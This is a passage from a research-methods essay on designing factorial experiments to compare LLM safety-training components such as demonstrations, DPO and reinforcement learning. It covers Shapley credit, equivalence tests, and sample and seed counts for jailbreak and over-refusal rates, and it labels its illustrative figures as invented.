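All the safety components should draw on the same harmful requests, and one model should write the demonstrations and both answers in each pair. Otherwise a difference between components could come from the data, and that difference can be large. Chang and colleagues replaced the old safety examples with an equal number of new ones, which contained the same number of refusals of harmful prompts. On one set of base models, the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge marked as not refused fell from 49% to 25%.

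Every arm also needs the same amount of training, and enough of it for differences to appear, since the objectives that Vennemeyer and colleagues compared diverged only after longer training.

The order of the stages matters too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two groups, mixed in different proportions. Most of the models favoured the majority more strongly than the data did. This exaggeration was weakest with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, but it remained strong when the last two stages were swapped. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a general reason to expect order to matter: an earlier stage changes the model outputs that reinforcement learning then trains on.

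The simplest solution is to use one stage order in all the main arms and test a second order in a few extra arms. Liu and colleagues isolated the last stage by using evenly mixed data in all earlier stages, so the model usually had no strong preference when the last stage began. The equivalent for safety is to use the placebo version of each earlier stage.

### Letting supporters tune their own method

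Every component should get the same number of trial runs, so that none is tuned more than the others. Kim and colleagues found that their SFT models' results depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples or the amount of computation.

The people who favour each method could tune it themselves. For example, DPO's supporters would choose the learning rate and β for the preference pairs, and supporters of reinforcement learning would choose the settings for that stage. Each team would get the same development prompts and the same number of trial runs per base model, say 12, but no access to the final tests. An independent team would then do the final runs. Before anyone saw a result, each team would confirm in writing that its settings were fair and say what result would count against its method.

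This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the combinations have no natural supporter. A setting that works well alone may be too strong after another safety stage. Each team could divide its trials between its component alone and the full package, then choose one compromise setting. With five components and three base models, the teams would need 180 trials. Promising settings often stand out early in a run, as Mahadik and colleagues found with DPO, so the teams could stop each trial a quarter of the way through. The trials would then take about as much compute as 45 full runs.

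### Why removing one component misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group tests only safety demonstrations and preference training, and measures these unsafe rates:

| | Without preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 40% | 12% |
| With demonstrations | 8% | 5% |

Demonstrations alone lower the unsafe rate by 32 points, and preference training alone lowers it by 28. But a developer who starts with the full package and removes demonstrations sees the rate rise by only 7 points, from 5% to 12%. Removing preference training instead raises it by only 3 points. The developer might wrongly conclude that neither technique matters much and that most of the safety comes from something else.

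If the two gains added up, the package would gain 32 + 28 = 60 points. It gains 35, so the interaction is a 25-point overlap, and either component alone provides most of the package's gain.

At least 20 of the 25 points of overlap are unavoidable, because an unsafe rate that starts at 40% can't fall by 60 points. Ratios avoid this problem. Demonstrations alone cut the unsafe rate to a fifth of its starting value, and preference training alone cuts it to three tenths. If each had the same proportional effect when combined with the other, both together would bring the rate to 40% × 0.2 × 0.3 = 2.4%. The actual rate is 5%, so the components still overlap, but less than the 25 points suggest. The group should decide in advance whether to use points or ratios, since the choice can change the conclusion.

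Researchers can see this only if they test all four combinations. Nguyen and colleagues set out their training methods in such a table, with preference training on one axis and written reasoning on the other, but left combining the two for future work. As a result, nobody can calculate how much the two overlap in their models.

Conversely, a component may do nothing alone but work in combination with others. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to apply DPO to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model before any SFT on safety data. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO might have done more after safety demonstrations had made refusals common enough to reinforce. A factorial experiment can detect both this kind of dependence and overlap between components.

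### Dividing the credit

Once the group has all four rates, it can split the total gain among the components using **Shapley values**, a method from cooperative game theory. A component's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it, averaged over every order in which the components could be added.

With two components there are only two orders. If demonstrations come first, they gain 32 points and preference training then adds 3. If preference training comes first, it gains 28 and demonstrations then add 7. The shares are:

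demonstrations: (32 + 7)/2 = 19.5 points

preference training: (28 + 3)/2 = 15.5 points

The shares sum to the total gain of 35. According to *Compositional RL* (2026), this is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal credit, a member that never changes anything gets none, and a member's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. Five components can join in 120 orders, but the calculation needs only the results for the 32 possible combinations.

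The shares divide credit fairly, but they are a poor guide to what a developer can leave out. If the package had ended at 8% instead of 5%, preference training would add nothing to demonstrations, yet its share would still be (28 + 0)/2 = 14 points. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same point about choosing inputs for a statistical model, where an input that adds no information beyond the others can still have a positive Shapley value. A developer who wants to save money should look at how much of the gain is lost when a component is removed, and one who wants to know whether a component can work at all should test it alone.

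The shares also don't explain why the techniques' effects overlap. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) describes the extreme case of two identical models, either of which can do the whole job. Each gets half the credit, but so would two quite different models that could each do the whole job. In the invented experiment, demonstrations and preference training might both work because they expose the model to refusals, which would then be a shared factor. Or they might reach the same score in different ways, with demonstrations teaching the model what to say and preference training making harmful answers less likely.

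To decide between these explanations, the group would have to remove refusals, the suspected common factor, from both components. It could rewrite the demonstrations and the preferred answers to steer the user to something safe instead. If the solo gains fell from 32 and 28 points to, say, 5 and 4, refusals would be a common factor. If only the gain from demonstrations fell, the two components would have worked in different ways.

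Published analyses have found this sort of overlap in real training. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides the gains from reinforcement learning in AI search agents among three roles: reasoning, making decisions and writing the answer. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the trained versions of these roles gained 11.0, 6.2 and 13.8 points on their own, a sum of 31.0, but the total gain was 19.5.

That analysis combined parts of trained and untrained agents, which takes much less compute than retraining but measures something different. *TopoSHAP* (2026) trained a different kind of neural network with each of the 64 subsets of six components, then compared the resulting Shapley values with those from switching components off in a finished network. The correlation was only 0.23, though part of the disagreement came from differences in data and scoring. Switching a component off shows whether the finished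 model relies on it, but only retraining can show whether the model would have learned to work without it.

Shares of the gain can also change during training. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on all 256 combinations of eight groups of arithmetic examples, using three seeds for each combination. The examples most like the test became the largest contributors only late in training, and some pairs of groups switched between overlapping and reinforcing each other. Researchers should therefore save each model at several points in training and calculate the shares at each.

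### When two methods count as equal

As with the small therapy trials, a difference in unsafe rates that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two arms are equal. To claim equivalence, the group needs an **equivalence test**. The group first sets a margin, the largest difference in either direction that it would regard as unimportant. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and calls the methods equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

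With a margin of 2 points either way, some invented results would lead to these conclusions:

| Difference in unsafe rate | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points | −0.8 to 2.6 | Undecided |
| 0.4 points | −0.7 to 1.5 | Equivalent |
| 1.1 points | 0.4 to 1.8 | Equivalent, although a small difference exists |
| 3.5 points | 2.3 to 4.7 | Different |

The group has to set the margin within which methods count as equal before it sees the results, or it could widen the margin until they do. A margin of 2 percentage points is reasonable when methods leave 30% of responses unsafe, but it would treat rates of 1% and 3% as equal, although the second model gives harmful help three times as often. For low rates, a limit on the ratio between them makes more sense.

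Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did something close to an equivalence test on the interactions between five changes to a small language model. The largest interaction between two changes was 0.0122 on his measure of prediction error, give or take 0.0043. Even the upper end, about 0.017, was below the 0.02 he treated as practically important. He could conclude that the gains mostly added up, even though several interactions were statistically distinguishable from zero. A non-significant result alone would not have justified that conclusion.

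### How many prompts

A small difference between two low rates takes a surprising number of prompts to detect. The same OLMo 3 checkpoint scored 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench in two runs. Suppose two models really did have those unsafe rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts per model would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

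With p₁ = 0.030 and p₂ = 0.039, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0666 / 0.000081, or roughly 6,400 prompts. SORRY-Bench supplied 436. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so seven disguised versions of one request don't count as seven prompts. Showing equivalence takes a similar number, about 5,000 prompts per model if both rates are really 3% and the margin is 1 point.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because only the prompts on which the models differ affect the comparison. Suppose both models give harmful help on 2.5% of prompts, the safer model alone does on another 0.5%, and the other model alone does on another 1.4%. Their rates are still 3.0% and 3.9%, but they differ on only 1.9% of prompts. The required number of prompts is then 7.84 × (0.019 − 0.009²) / 0.009², or about 1,800.

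Pairing helps more when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues measured how often their models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. For two models with the same base model and safety training, these rates had a correlation of 0.98 across prompts, after correction for sampling noise. Changing the safety examples in SFT lowered the correlation between models from the same base to 0.56. Pairing will therefore help less when comparing arms with different safety training than when comparing repeated runs of one method.

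### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

Testing one model on a million prompts would measure that model's unsafe rate very precisely, but it wouldn't show what rate the same method would produce if training were repeated. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmfulness scores of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one of their models three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their Greek reasoning test. The differences between datasets that they had been interpreting were all smaller than this 7.7-point range.

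Chang and colleagues separated the sources of such variation with 150 models of 1 billion parameters. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave every base model the same safety training with two different seeds. The share of jailbreak prompts that a model failed to refuse varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs on the same data and 2.1 points between seeds of the safety training. Sampling of the responses contributed only 0.15 points, and collecting more responses from each model could have reduced only this part of the variation.

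The uncertainty in an average over B base models with S safety-training seeds each follows from these figures:

standard error = √(2.7²/B + 2.1²/(B × S))

With one seed on one base model, the estimate of a method's typical unsafe rate has a standard error of 3.4 points. Running four seeds on that base model lowers the error to 2.9 points, while running one seed on each of three base models lowers it to 2.0 with one fewer run. A group that wants to estimate the typical rate should therefore add base models before seeds.

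The comparison between methods is easier, provided every arm uses the same base models, because a base model that is unusually easy to attack will affect all the arms. If it affects them equally, only the 2.1 points remain. The number of runs per method needed to detect a difference d with 80% power is then about:

2 × (2.8 × 2.1 / d)²

That is about three runs for a difference of 5 points, or slightly more because the spread has to be estimated, and about 85 for a difference of 0.9 points. The spread will probably be smaller for methods that bring unsafe rates close to zero, since Chang and colleagues measured it on models that, by the judge's count, failed to refuse about half the prompts. A few pilot runs would be enough to check. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who had a larger spread and wanted 90% power, calculated that they needed about 11 seeds per arm for their largest effect and 40 for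 a smaller one, but they lacked the resources to run either number.

The base models should come from different families and, if possible, include one much larger model, because results can reverse with size. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) analyzed all 32 combinations of five add-ons for AI agents and found that the pattern of interference between add-ons reversed between models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

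### Running half the combinations

Five components can be combined in 32 ways. With three base models and four seeds each, testing them all would take 384 runs. A **fractional factorial design** tests a balanced selection instead.

An experimenter can choose half the combinations by assigning +1 to each active component and −1 to each placebo, then keeping the combinations whose five numbers multiply to +1. These are the 5 arms with one active component, the 10 with three and the 1 with all five. Each component is active in 8 of the 16 arms, so 192 runs divided equally among the arms give 96 runs with the active component and 96 with its placebo. Testing each component in a separate experiment of the same size would take 960 runs.

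The saving introduces **aliasing**, which means that some effects can't be distinguished from each other. In the chosen combinations, the number for demonstrations always equals the product of the other four. A joint effect of those four components, beyond their individual effects and those of smaller groups, would therefore look like an effect of demonstrations. Similarly, an interaction between two components is indistinguishable from a joint effect of the other three. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because the combinations stay the same.

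Such complicated effects are usually small. If they are negligible, the half design is enough to estimate the Shapley values too. But in *CO-GRAFT* the joint effect of all three roles was 7.7 points, nearly as large as the interactions between pairs, so the group should run a few of the missing combinations to check that these effects are negligible.

Sengupta used this half design for his five changes, running each of the 16 combinations with two seeds. One of the changes, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, reduced prediction error by 0.019 when he added it to the basic model, but it made no detectable difference when averaged over the 16 combinations. He points out that this doesn't show the gate is useless in the full package, because he didn't run the full package without it.

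Repeating the runs with a second seed also changed his conclusions. With one seed, he had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, and his estimate was about six times too high. He could distinguish the effects of only three of the five changes from that much noise. With the second seed, he found that a fourth also helped.

A safety study needs the comparison that Sengupta's lacks, so the group should add six arms to the 16: the placebo arm, and the full package with each component removed in turn. That makes 22 arms and 264 runs, plus the random-label control. Testing each removal would mean comparing 12 runs with 12 others, enough to detect a difference of about 2.4 points if the spread is 2.1 and the effect is similar on every base model. A smaller group could start with Sengupta's 32 runs on one base model as a screen, then repeat only the interesting arms on other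 base models.

Cutting the design further is risky because the experiment has to measure overlap between components. With 8 of the 32 combinations, it could not distinguish the average effect of some components from the interaction between two others.

### Naming the outcomes and predictions in advance

An unsafe rate alone would miss much of what the components do. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), SFT taught a model to refuse fluently in Hausa. Adding DPO did not improve fluency, but it cut refusals of harmless requests to 11% while the model still refused every harmful one. A study that counted only refusals of harmful requests would have found no benefit from DPO.

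The group could name four main outcomes: attack success on kinds of attack that appear in no training data, over-refusal, the misalignment rate in scenarios with tools, and attack success after a fixed amount of further training on ordinary tasks. The further training is worth including because models that score alike at first can differ after it, as Lu and colleagues found when DPO followed SFT. The attacks should be varied. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates on pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and the most effective template was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. A test built around one model's worst weakness could therefore make the comparison unfair.

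Publishing the predictions before the runs makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result. Chang and colleagues predicted that models from the same base would still fail on similar prompts after the safety data changed, and they stated in advance how they would interpret a correlation in each of three ranges. The correlation fell in the lowest range, so they restricted their claim to models with the same safety training.

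The group could commit to using "equivalent" to mean that the difference passed the equivalence test, and "helps" to mean that a component produced a gain over the same training with that component's placebo.

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The full package is equivalent to the placebo arm | The gain over the base model comes from assistant training in general, not from safety content |
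| One component helps in every combination, and the others are equivalent to their placebos | That component is a specific ingredient of the methods that use it |
| Several components help alone, but removing any one costs little | The components overlap, through either a common factor or separate routes |
| Taking one shared element out of several components removes most of each one's gain | The shared element is a common factor |
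| A component helps only when another is active | The gain belongs to the combination, and neither component deserves it alone |
| Random labels and rewards work as well as real ones | The information about which answers are safer is not the cause |
| Preference pairs and reinforcement learning are equivalent with the same requests | The choice between those two objectives matters little under these conditions |
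| A component helps on some base models and not on others | The gain depends on the base model, so no general ranking of methods holds |
| Arms are equivalent on familiar requests but differ on new attacks or after further training | The familiar requests were too easy a test, and the methods taught different things |
| The confidence intervals extend beyond the margin and include zero | The experiment was too small to decide |
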